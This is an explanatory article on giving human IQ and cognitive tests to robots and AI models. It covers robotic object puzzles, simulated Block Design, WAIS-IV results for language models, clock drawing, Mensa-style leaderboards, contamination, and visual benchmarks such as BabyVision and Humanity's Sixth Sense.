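A person comparing two weights would probably lift or hold them. The robot learned much more by pushing them, and holding them was barely better than guessing. Pressing the sound cylinders probably worked well because they fell over and made a noise. Some high scores may therefore depend on incidental details of the movement and the table, and might drop if either changed.

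The best scores in the table somewhat overstate the robot's ability, because no one can tell which context is best until they see the results. A child has to discover which property matters. Schenck's fairer tests combined several contexts, and accuracy generally rose as he added more. With enough contexts, the software paired the sound boxes (the fourth set) perfectly.

The best way to set the weights was usually to let the software practise on four of the six pairs and then test it on the other two. Guessing is right half the time when only two pairs remain, so Schenck compared methods using Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

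$$\kappa = \frac{P(a) - P(e)}{1 - P(e)}$$

In this formula, $P(a)$ is the accuracy and $P(e)$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A kappa of 0 means the robot did no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. The robot scored 0.97 when pairing the pressure cylinders based on force, and 0.03 when pairing the weight cylinders by holding them.

The second puzzle asked for the next object in a sequence. Schenck illustrates this with three triangles of increasing size and four candidates for the next one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The robot's version used real objects, including cones and pressure cylinders, and the software chose the object whose distances from the others best continued the order. Schenck, Sinapov and colleagues report in *Which Object Fits Best?* that some contexts were nearly perfect on their own for certain pairing and ordering tasks, because the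 objects differed mainly in one property.

### A matrix made of jars

The third puzzle is closer to the Wechsler Matrix Reasoning subtest. Schenck and colleagues prepared 36 plastic jars of the same shape, one for every combination of three colours, three weights and four kinds of contents (glass beads, rice, beans and screws). The robot performed its ten movements ten times on each jar, and a camera recorded the colour. The researchers then generated 500 puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of jars with the lower-right corner empty and eight candidates to fill it.

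In one puzzle, one complete row of jars is blue and the other is green, and both go from heavy to medium to light. The third row starts with a heavy red jar and a medium red jar, so the answer must be light and red. The jars' contents follow no rule.

The software did not have labels such as "red" or "heavy". In the most successful version, it sorted the jars into groups for each context and set the distance between two jars at 0 if they were in the same group and 1 if they were not. It then gave each candidate *O* a penalty,

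$$q(O) = \sum_{D} A_D \sum_{j=1}^{2}\bigl(D(M_{3j}, O) - E_{Dj}\bigr)^2$$

and chose the candidate with the lowest total. Here *D* is the distance in one context and $M_{3j}$ is the *j*th jar in the bottom row. $E_{Dj}$ is the average distance between the *j*th jar and the last jar in the complete rows. The weight $A_D$ is 1 when the complete rows agree exactly and falls to 0 when they contradict each other. The software also calculated the same penalty for the columns and added the two.

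Suppose the groups for one context match the colours exactly. In the complete rows, the last jar is at distance 0 from the other two, so a candidate that is not red gets a penalty. If another context separates the weights, the last jar is at distance 1 from both the heavy and the medium jar, so only a light jar fits. All three jars in the blue row hold rice, while the green row has one jar of rice and two of beans. Because these rows follow different patterns, the software gives the contents a weight of 0 and ignores them.

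The software solved 497 of the 500 puzzles, or 99.4%, where guessing would give 12.5%. It reached this score only after practising on 450 puzzles with known answers for each round of testing, which it used to discard unhelpful contexts. Both versions without this practice chose the wrong jar in the example above.

This score is not equivalent to a human score on Matrix Reasoning. The puzzles have no norms, and all 500 came from the same generator and used the same 36 jars, each of which the robot had already handled 100 times. The rules were also simpler than those in Raven's test. A property could stay constant, rise, fall, or take each of several values in turn, but the researchers left out rules that add or subtract figures. Many puzzles contained more clues than necessary, and the software did better on those.

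In another way, the robot's task was harder than a person's, because it had to handle the jars to find out their weight and contents, whereas all the properties in a printed matrix are visible. But the robot was very slow, taking about 15 seconds for each of the 4,800 movements in the pairing experiment, including the time spent changing objects. At that rate, performing the ten movements once on each of the 16 jars in a new matrix puzzle would take 40 minutes.

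### Block Design in simulation

Kunda's group wanted to understand how people solve Block Design, so they needed a more detailed account of the process than PERI's builders gave. *A Computational Exploration of Problem-Solving Strategies and Gaze Behaviors* (Kunda, El Banani and Rehg, 2016) describes their program, which solves an item on a simulated table. The table has four areas: the printed pattern, the pile of blocks, the space for building and a "hand" that holds one block. A simulated gaze moves between them, and the program receives an image only of the place where the gaze is pointed.

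The simplest version looks at one square of the pattern and stores an image of it. It then looks at the pile and searches for a block with a matching top face. If there isn't one, it takes the closest match and rotates it until it matches well enough. It then places the block and looks back at the pattern for the next square. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times on the same nine-block pattern and counted the gaze movements.

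A version that could remember all nine squares looked at the pattern only once. Another version took blocks from the pile at random and rotated each one to fit. It needed fewer gaze movements than the version that searched the pile, because the searching version spent a long time inspecting blocks and still had to rotate many of them.

The program compared images by the share of pixels that matched. When it required a 95% match, it made no mistakes. At 64%, it built the correct pattern only 25.4% of the time, mostly because it accepted a solid face where a divided one belonged. A robot with imprecise vision could fail in the same way even if its hands worked perfectly.

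No part of this model ran on a robot. The simulated hand could not drop a block or place one crookedly, because every block snapped to an invisible grid. The simulation also did not measure time. The model's perfect score is evidence that a simple cycle of looking, matching and placing is enough to solve a Block Design item when movement is not difficult.

### Watching people build

The group has also used cameras to track real blocks as people built with them. For *Quantifying Human Behavior on the Block Design Test Through Automated Multi-Level Analysis* (2018), Cha, Ainooson and Kunda filmed college students from above and analysed 41 attempts by seven of them. In each video frame, the software found the building area, divided it into squares and classified each square as empty, red, white, or split between red and white in one of four orientations.

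Simple colour averaging agreed with a researcher's labels 68% of the time. People's hands often covered the blocks, so the software detected hands and kept the previous result while they were in the way, which raised agreement to 69%. Agreement reached 81% when the software also filled brief gaps in which it could not recognize a block, reusing the block's label if it was the same before and after the gap.

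An accuracy of 81% per square would be too low for a robot that needs to check its own work. If errors were independent, the robot would read all nine squares of a pattern correctly only about 15% of the time, though in practice errors tend to occur together, for instance when the table moves. The problem was partly the camera, which captured each quarter of a block in only about three by three pixels, and a better one should help a good deal. But the researchers had also made the task easier than the standard test by using oversized blocks, a green tablecloth and a blue outline around the building area.

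Cha and colleagues also compared people's block-placing order with five simulated strategies, such as working row by row or starting with the corners. This comparison used labels that a researcher had entered by hand. People rarely followed any one strategy exactly, and the team had to omit a 42nd attempt because its order was too irregular for their labelling scheme.

In 2020 the group added a wearable eye tracker for a demonstration on American television. Kunda recounts in *Our Research on the Block Design Test* that the journalist Anderson Cooper and Dan Burger, a software developer on the autism spectrum, each solved 14 patterns, and Burger was faster on every one. On a difficult 16-block pattern, Burger looked at the design only once or twice for each block, while Cooper looked at it more than ten times before placing his last block. Burger also looked at the pile of blocks before almost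 every move. Kunda suspects that he was choosing blocks that already showed the face he needed, but two people are too few to test this.

The same habit could help a robot, because a simple gripper can lift a cube and set it down more easily than it can turn one over. If nine cubes lie at random, the chance that at least one shows the required kind of face (red, white or divided) is $1 - (2/3)^9$, or about 97%. That chance falls to one in three when only one cube is left. Examiners also do not lay the cubes out at random, so a robot taking the real test would still have to turn some over.

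## IQ test batteries given to general AI models

PERI and the Iowa robot followed procedures that programmers had written for particular kinds of item. A general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 needs no new programming for each subtest, because researchers can type in the question. But they first have to turn every item into text or an image file, which can raise or lower the score.

Spoken subtests are the easiest to convert. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes an early trial in which a psychologist gave ChatGPT written versions of five of the six verbal subtests in the WAIS-III. The psychologist left out the sixth, Digit Span, reasoning that a chatbot lacks the neural circuitry that briefly stores a name or number. Other researchers gave Digit Span to ten models in 2024, and nine earned the highest possible score, probably because typed numbers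 stay in the prompt, whereas a person taking the test has to remember numbers the examiner says aloud.

### Turning the WAIS-IV into prompts

The 2024 scores come from the WAIS-IV study by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, which is still the most complete attempt to give a Wechsler battery to AI models. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All ten took seven verbal and memory subtests, and the six that accepted images as well as text also took four picture subtests.

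Each prompt contained the manual's instructions and worked example. For Matrix Reasoning, the model received the picture and had to name the numbered option that belonged in the empty square. One of two clinical psychologists scored each answer, and the two discussed ambiguous answers until they agreed.

The prompts helped the models most on memory tasks. A person taking Digit Span must remember the digits while repeating or reversing them. A model can refer back to the digits at every step of its answer, as a person could if the examiner provided a card showing them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversions gave the models this kind of advantage. Arithmetic has the same problem, because a person must remember the numbers in a word problem the examiner reads aloud.

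Other details of the testing put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers kept phrases such as "Listen" and "Just say what I say", and some models replied that they could not hear. They asked no follow-up questions, whereas an examiner may ask a person to say more about a vague definition. They did remove a reminder that a problem could be repeated only once, because models often responded by asking for the repetition instead of answering.

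The conversion changed the picture subtests less, because a person taking them also looks at a picture, hears a short instruction and can usually answer with a number. The wording of the prompts is therefore a poor explanation for very low scores on these subtests.

### The 2024 scores

The table shows the results for the six models that accepted images. The first three columns are index scores (human mean 100), and the last four are scaled scores (human mean 10).

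| Model | Verbal Comprehension | Working Memory | Perceptual Reasoning | Matrix Reasoning | Visual Puzzles | Figure Weights | Picture Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
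| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

Eight of the ten models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension, and nine scored at or above the 99.5th for working memory. Of the six models tested on perceptual reasoning, five scored below the 1st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th.

Many of these scores are at the limits of what the test can measure. Every model repeated nine digits, the longest sequence on the test, as do 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29. The test cannot show whether a model would have failed at ten digits or at a thousand. At the low end, a model could get a scaled score of 1 whether it almost solved the easiest items or was guessing.

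An unremarkable index score can also hide extreme results. Gemini Nano, a very small text-only model, had a verbal index of 89, just below the average range. It earned the maximum of 19 on Information, which tests general knowledge, but 4 on Vocabulary and the minimum of 1 on Similarities. It could repeat nine digits in order but only three in reverse, while about 98% of people in the age group can reverse at least three.

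All six models that took Picture Completion earned the minimum score. In an illustration of this subtest, the test-taker has to notice that a woman casts no shadow, although the sign next to her does. The models also did badly on Visual Puzzles, which requires people to rotate and combine shapes in their heads.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 1 on both Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights, but its later Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 and 10, which suggested that visual scores would improve. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues nevertheless thought that gradual improvements might not close the gap, and that models might need separate, specialized systems for processing images.

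The choice of subtests made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score look better. The Perceptual Reasoning Index normally combines Block Design, Matrix Reasoning and Visual Puzzles, but the researchers replaced Block Design with Figure Weights, as the test rules allow. Claude's three scores added up to 20, for an index of 81. GPT-4o's total was 9, for an index of 58. If Claude had instead received the minimum score of 1 on Block Design, its total would have been 11, and its index would probably have been only a little higher than GPT-4o's. The researchers left out all the speed subtests, so the models have three index scores but no full-scale IQ.

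### Newer models on similar items

These scores are for models from 2024. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have given the WAIS-IV, the WAIS-5 or the Stanford–Binet to newer models. The closest substitute is the AIQ Benchmark, a set of 428 items, most of them in the style of Wechsler subtests. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote the items and gave them to successive models up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their paper, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, also reprints the 2024 scores, apparently with the perceptual indexes of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus swapped.

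Two AIQ subtests come close to measuring the effect of converting a picture into words. Both have 39 items about balanced scales, based on the same mathematics, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows them in pictures. In one of the harder items, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The question is what would balance five rectangles.

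The three equations contain four unknown weights, so they determine only the weights' proportions, not their actual values. If a heart weighs 8 units, a triangle weighs 13, a rectangle 11 and a square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55, and the only answer choice with the same weight is two hearts and three triangles (16 + 39).

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for three generations of Google's larger model.

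| AIQ subtest | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced scales, in words | 61.5 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Balanced scales, in pictures | 28.2 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |
| Reversing a sequence of digits | 55.6 | 88.9 | 100 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better when the scales were described in words than when they were shown as pictures. An experimenter who describes the pictures to such a model removes much of the difficulty, as Evans did when he typed in coordinates for ANALOGY. The gap had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 38 of 39 items correctly in each form.

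Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that these models have a deep, built-in bias towards language, and describe performance on some visual tasks as largely stagnant. Their figures only partly support this. Language-based reasoning improved first, and the newest model still has more trouble with missing parts and visual patterns than with balanced scales. But it found 39 of 49 omissions in the missing-part subtest, compared with 27 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a built-in bias should not have disappeared from the balanced-scales task within a few generations of models. The researchers also offer a less fundamental explanation, that the models' training data contained too few suitable images.

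They summarized overall progress with a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_m + u_t + v_i$$

Here *p* is the probability that AI model *m* correctly answers item *i* in subtest *t*, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $u_t$ and $v_i$ account for differences in difficulty between subtests and items. The term $\beta_m$ compares each AI model with Gemini 1.5 Flash. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it is 3.95, so its odds of answering correctly are $e^{3.95}$, or about 52, times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. If Gemini 1.5 Flash has a 20% chance of solving an item, the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro about a 93% chance. The 3.95 figure combines verbal, memory and visual subtests, so it overstates progress on some and understates it on others.

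The AIQ Benchmark has no human norms, so its results cannot be converted into IQs. But the researchers deliberately made many items harder than Wechsler's. The visual patterns include doubling and the Fibonacci sequence, and the memory items contain up to 1,600 digits or letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore almost certainly score above the minimum on Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights today. It is less clear whether it would reach the human average on every picture subtest, particularly Visual Puzzles, which has no counterpart in the AIQ Benchmark.

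Other recent benchmarks borrow from psychological tests without reproducing them. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) sets tasks based on the Wechsler scale for preschool children in a simple grid world. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes an adaptation of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. In the easy text version, GPT-5 was right 84% of the time and completed six rules. Some errors are unavoidable because the rule changes without warning.

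### A self-scoring test

*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher visual scores than the WAIS-IV study did for models from roughly the same period. The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, a test with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual questions. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones.

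In *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, Petrova (2026) reports that researchers gave AI models a self-scoring IQ test first published in 1996. People who take such a test normally mark their own answers and look up the corresponding IQ. The researchers set each model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. A model then gives its most probable answer, so its score depends less on luck than a person's score in a single sitting does.

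The IQ of 103 is an average over very uneven results, so it does not show average human performance with pictures. In one section, the models had to count the shapes hidden in a larger pattern of overlapping figures, and every model got every question wrong. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones, and no model got more than 20% on a section about finding missing numbers. Sanghi and Dowe's small program could already continue common number sequences in 2003, though the questions here may have been harder.

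The gap between a visual IQ of 103 and a Perceptual Reasoning Index of 50 or 58 is far too large to be due to chance. The two tests use different items, and the self-scoring test is unlikely to have norms as careful as Wechsler's. It had also been on sale for more than 25 years, so some of its questions and answers may have been in the models' training data (contamination), which would raise their scores. The Wechsler result is better evidence for comparing models with the average human, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any single "visual IQ" for a machine.

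The largest models had estimated IQs of 111 to 131, compared with 89 to 110 for the smallest, which had about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Abdelkarim and colleagues also tried letting models criticize each other's answers before a second attempt. A small model did better after criticism from a large one, but a large model did worse after criticism from a small one. The largest models gained almost nothing from criticizing their own answers. No IQ test lets a person revise answers with a reviewer's help, so scores from this procedure are not comparable with human ones.

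### How marking changes an IQ

The clinical psychologists in the WAIS-IV study could give credit for a correct answer however a model phrased it, but automatic marking can reject a correct answer because of its wording. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers with a full sentence about Paris. A program that accepts only the word "Paris" would mark this wrong.

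Reddy scored 1,800 answers from models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in two ways, once by exact match and once with another AI model as judge. On quantitative questions, GPT-5 scored 28% by exact match and 97% according to the judge. He then converted raw scores into IQs with the usual formula,

$$IQ = 100 + 15 \times \frac{X - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *X* is the model's score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the human mean and standard deviation. GPT-5 came out at 100 and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro at 115. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an IQ of 121 by this formula but only 81 by a second method, which took the difficulty of the questions into account.

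These IQs are too unreliable to show how newer models compare with people. Reddy does not explain where the human mean and standard deviation come from, and four of the eight models in his ranking score exactly 85, 100 or 115, which would be a strange coincidence in real measurements. On knowledge questions, every model supposedly matched the expected answer 100% of the time, but the judge accepted only 25% to 62% of the same answers. The judge's instructions, as printed, assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers. Marking mistakes would explain much of the inconsistency more simply than Reddy's conclusion that human tests cannot measure AI models at all.

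Some published IQs for AI do not come from IQ tests. *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale* describes a website that estimates IQ from scores on twelve AI benchmarks, including difficult mathematics and programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with an estimated IQ in the mid-130s. The site's creator designed the conversion curves himself, so this figure does not mean that the model outscored 99% of a human sample on anything. Popular rankings based on puzzles from Mensa, the high-IQ society, do use test items.

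### Drawing a clock

The batteries described so far all require answers in words or numbers. In *Evidence of Cognitive Deficits and Developmental Advances in Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, McGiffin and colleagues (2024) instead asked twelve models to draw a clock showing ten past nine. Doctors use clock drawing to screen for dementia because it requires planning the layout, remembering the instructions and knowing how the hands show the time. The researchers used the version in the Wechsler Memory Scale, which awards up to 15 points for the numbers, outline, hands and centre. The points are converted into a final score from 0 to 4, where 4 is normal.

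Some models generated a picture directly. The text models wrote code in SVG, a format that describes shapes by their coordinates, and a computer then displayed the drawing. To draw a hand of length *r* from a centre at $(c_x, c_y)$, a model needs to find the coordinates of its tip:

$$x = c_x + r\sin\theta, \qquad y = c_y - r\cos\theta$$

The angle $\theta$ is measured clockwise from twelve, so at ten past nine the minute hand is at 60 degrees and the hour hand is at 275 degrees. A model can therefore draw the clock by trigonometry. This removes the motor difficulty of the human task, but the model draws without looking at the page, so it cannot see a misplaced number and correct it.

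Only GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro put the clock hands in the right place. Most models drew a recognizable clock but made other mistakes, such as leaving out or repeating numbers, and some image generators added human hands. GPT-4o received a final score of 4 (normal) for a generated picture and 2 (impaired) for a clock drawn with code, though neither clock showed the right time.

A final score of 4 is also a low standard, since a clock with the wrong time can earn it. It means that a drawing gives little reason to suspect dementia, not that its maker draws as well as the average adult. The results are also uncertain because each model had only one attempt, some scores differ between the text and the results table, and the printed marking criteria describe hands showing ten past eleven instead of ten past nine.

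The researchers then showed five models a picture of a clock at 5:45 and asked for the time. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet read it correctly. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two models that had drawn the right time, both answered 9:00, apparently because the minute hand pointed to the nine. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude from the reading test that the models did not understand how clocks represent time. For these two models, a vision problem seems more likely, because they had just calculated the correct positions for both hands.

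A single clock is limited evidence, but a larger study also found serious weaknesses in vision. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three models 51 visual tests from six batteries, following clinical instructions as closely as possible where they existed. The researchers compared the models with published human norms on 24 tests and with 60 adults they tested online on the other 27. They scanned the images for six clinical tests from materials not available on the internet and generated new images for another 22, so contamination could not have helped the models there. The models could attempt all 51 tests but performed far worse than people on many of them.

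## Visual puzzle scores and controlled tests of machine vision

Some AI models do very well on picture puzzles but poorly on clinical vision tests. Aigazine reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview has an IQ of 141 on a puzzle test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, yet the same model scored about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds on a set of simple visual tasks. Both results can be correct, because the puzzle score appears to come from a version of the test that described the pictures in words. Even when a model has to look at the pictures, a matrix puzzle requires less exact vision than following a tangled line or counting the blocks in a stack.

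### The Tracking AI leaderboard

The score of 141 comes from Tracking AI, an independent website that repeatedly gives the same tests to many AI models and ranks them. Its best-known test is Mensa Norway's online test, which has 35 matrix puzzles and a time limit for people. According to TAO Daily, a model's score is a rolling average of seven attempts. If a model refuses to answer, the site repeats the question up to ten times and marks the last answer. Repeating questions keeps refusals from counting as errors, and averaging makes luck matter less than it does for a person who takes the test once.

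The essay *AIs ranked by IQ* reports that several models all failed matrix tests shown to them as pictures. But ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture that it had misread. To find out how much of the failure was "bad vision" and how much was "bad thinking", the writer described all 35 puzzles in words, with enough detail that a clever blind person could in theory have drawn them. ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which was enough to work out an IQ.

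A text description of a puzzle might read, "The first square has a black dot in the top left corner, the second has one in the top right corner and the third has one in the bottom right corner." Whoever wrote this has already decided that the dots matter and that their positions should be described as corners. The model only has to infer that the dot moves clockwise, so the text version tests reasoning but leaves out most of the visual work.

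Tracking AI ranks the text and image versions of a model separately. In June 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked first with 135, and Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) reports that the top ten models were all text-only. The image versions have since improved, but unevenly. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 with text, according to Aigazine, and 135 with images, according to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro shared first place with 145. That month, however, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 130 with text and only 82 with images.

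Claude's two scores are at about the 98th and 12th percentiles. Since the puzzles are the same, most of that gap must come from trouble reading the pictures. GPT-5.4 Pro had no such trouble, so some models have largely overcome this weakness. Small differences at the top of the ranking mean little, because a model that scores above 140 has presumably solved nearly all 35 puzzles.

All of these IQs also come from matrix reasoning items alone. Matrix reasoning is one of seven subtests in the WAIS-5 full-scale IQ, so even a perfect score on it would leave the other six untested.

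### Contamination and the private test

The Mensa Norway test is especially exposed to contamination because anyone can open it in a browser, and a model's training data may include web pages that discuss the solutions. The model could then answer a puzzle correctly without working out the rule. Examiners keep the Wechsler items secret for a similar reason.

Tracking AI also has an "offline" test, whose puzzles it keeps off the internet. o3 scored 136 on the Mensa test and 116 on the offline one in the week of its release in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The first score is at the 99th percentile and the second at about the 86th.

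Contamination could explain the 20-point difference, but so could harder puzzles or less careful norms. If the same group of people took both tests and also scored 20 points lower on the private one, contamination wouldn't be needed to explain the difference. Outsiders can't easily check this because the private puzzles are secret from researchers as well as AI developers. Even so, 116 is well above the human average.

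OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 reportedly scored 136 on the image version of the private test. If that is right, memorized answers no longer explain the best scores well, and at least one model can see and solve new matrix puzzles better than most people can. Practice could still have raised the score, because matrix puzzles use a limited stock of rules, such as rotation and steady progression, and a model may have trained on thousands of puzzles that use them. The test's norms are meant for people who have seen few or no such puzzles.

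### Tasks that young children can do

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to test vision with as little help as possible from language and general knowledge. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, chose about 100 example pictures, and searched the internet for similar ones. They kept 388 of about 4,000 candidates and wrote a question about each. Two experts had to agree on every answer. The tasks include matching an object to its shadow, finding a way through a maze and working out how folded paper will look.

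Sixteen adults answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the 22 kinds of task.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |
| Continuing a pattern of rotations | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 |
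| Choosing how a 3D structure looks from another side | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 19.8 |
| Finding the figure that differs | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Finding figures that are the same | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Following lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Counting blocks in a stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |

The patterns at the top of the table are BabyVision's closest equivalent to a matrix puzzle, and the two leading models got some of their best scores on them. Both did far worse at counting blocks, which requires including the hidden ones. If a drawing shows a block on the second level, for example, there must be another block underneath holding it up.

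To compare the models with children, Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the tasks to 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12) during a 45-minute lesson. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, or about four correct answers out of 20. The comparison gives only a rough idea of a model's "visual age" because it used few tasks and all the children came from one school.

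The 94.1% isn't quite the score of an average person either, because all sixteen adults had at least a bachelor's degree. BabyVision has no norms, so 49.7% can't be converted to an IQ. But adults found most of the tasks very easy, so a person who failed half of them would probably be far below average.

### Newer models and the use of code

On BabyVision, later models have done much better when they could write and run Python programs to analyse the picture. *Kimi K2.6*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of its 2026 model, reports that the model scored 39.8% without Python and 68.5% with it. Another model in the same comparison went from 49.7% to 80.2%, still 14 points below the adults. Without Python, the best model in the comparison scored 51.6%, hardly more than Gemini 3 Pro Preview had.

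A program can help because it works with the picture's individual pixels. For example, it can follow a red line by starting at one end and moving from each red pixel to the next, continuing in the same direction at crossings. The model has to devise this method and write the code, but the program then keeps track of the line.

Chen and colleagues have published their questions, so newer models may have scored higher because they saw the questions in training. But this is unlikely to explain the improvement with Python, because the same model answered the same questions both times.

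A person taking an IQ test isn't allowed to use a ruler or a computer, so a score obtained with Python doesn't reflect normal test conditions. It is less clear which software counts as an aid for a robot, because its cameras already depend on software and a line-following program would be one more part of how it sees. The rules of a human test don't settle this.

### IQ-style questions shown as pictures

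*IQBench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of IQ-style questions than matrix puzzles or children's tasks. It has 500 questions on ten topics, each shown as an image. The team wrote new questions and edited or redrew many of the pictures to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best average, 61.5%. It got 94% of the number series right, 86% of the deductive puzzles with figures and 60% of the figure series, but only 34% of the questions about three-dimensional objects. The six models with results on all ten topics scored between 18% and 40% on the three-dimensional questions.

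These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The order of difficulty is more informative than the exact scores, and it is similar to the order in BabyVision. Models were good at rules about numbers and flat figures, and poor at imagining solid objects. Not every error on a picture test is due to bad vision. o4-mini scored 2% and 14% on the two sets of anagrams, but some language models still struggle to rearrange letters even when they can read them.

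Pham and colleagues also assessed the models' explanations, since a model can pick the right option for the wrong reason. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated 82% of o4-mini's explanations of the three-dimensional questions as correct. Three human experts reviewed a sample and accepted 20%, 30% and 20% of the explanations on that topic. The AI judge apparently accepted fluent explanations of pictures that o4-mini had misread. But the experts also disagreed with each other. For example, on one set of anagrams, the first expert accepted 90% of the explanations and the second accepted none.

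### Judging everyday scenes

The pictures in these tests are mostly drawings, whereas a robot sees real objects. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 288 questions about images and 234 about videos, all of which an attentive adult should be able to answer without special knowledge. One question is whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars. Another is what the hidden label on a beaker must read, given that the labels on the neighbouring beakers go up in equal steps. A model has to answer in its own words and meet every marking criterion.

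Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. Among the 25 models tested in the October 2026 paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 53.6%. Scale Labs, which publishes the leaderboard, has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, give or take 4.2 points, so the two models are practically level. The gap between people and models is therefore current, unlike gaps measured only with models from 2025 or earlier. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it could rarely answer from the wording of the questions alone.

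The total score measures more than vision. Guo and colleagues rejected questions that a close-up of the picture would answer, because they wanted people to infer something the picture doesn't directly show. Many questions are about people's intentions and social roles, which are irrelevant to tests with blocks. GPT-6 Astra also scored 53.6% on the questions about objects and space, compared with 94.9% for people.

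The researchers analyzed 8,573 wrong answers and attributed 53% of them to misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faces, and 41% to failing to infer something the picture doesn't show. They attributed only 5% to bad reasoning about facts the model had got right. In questions about whether an action was physically possible, 62% of the errors were about size and fit.

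Thinking for longer didn't reliably help. On questions about past events, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 64% to 50% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort by one level. Models gained more from looking again. On a subset of the questions, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked inside Anthropic's Claude Code, a harness (software that feeds a model information and carries out its commands). It typically took 72 steps per question. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% in OpenAI's Codex harness.

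The second look barely helped with depth. When one object overlaps another in a photograph, a model may wrongly conclude that the two are lined up or touching. Across four combinations of model and harness, total errors fell from 944 to 759, but these errors fell only from 102 to 101. Guo and colleagues explain that zooming in on a flat image can't recover depth the camera lost.

### How a model can solve a matrix and lose a line

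A matrix puzzle loses almost nothing when someone describes it in words. Its shapes have a few clear properties, such as "black", "striped" or "turned upside down", and the rule connects them. Once a model has the right description, it can treat the puzzle as a problem in logic. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra similarly turned unfamiliar game-like environments into compact logical rules.

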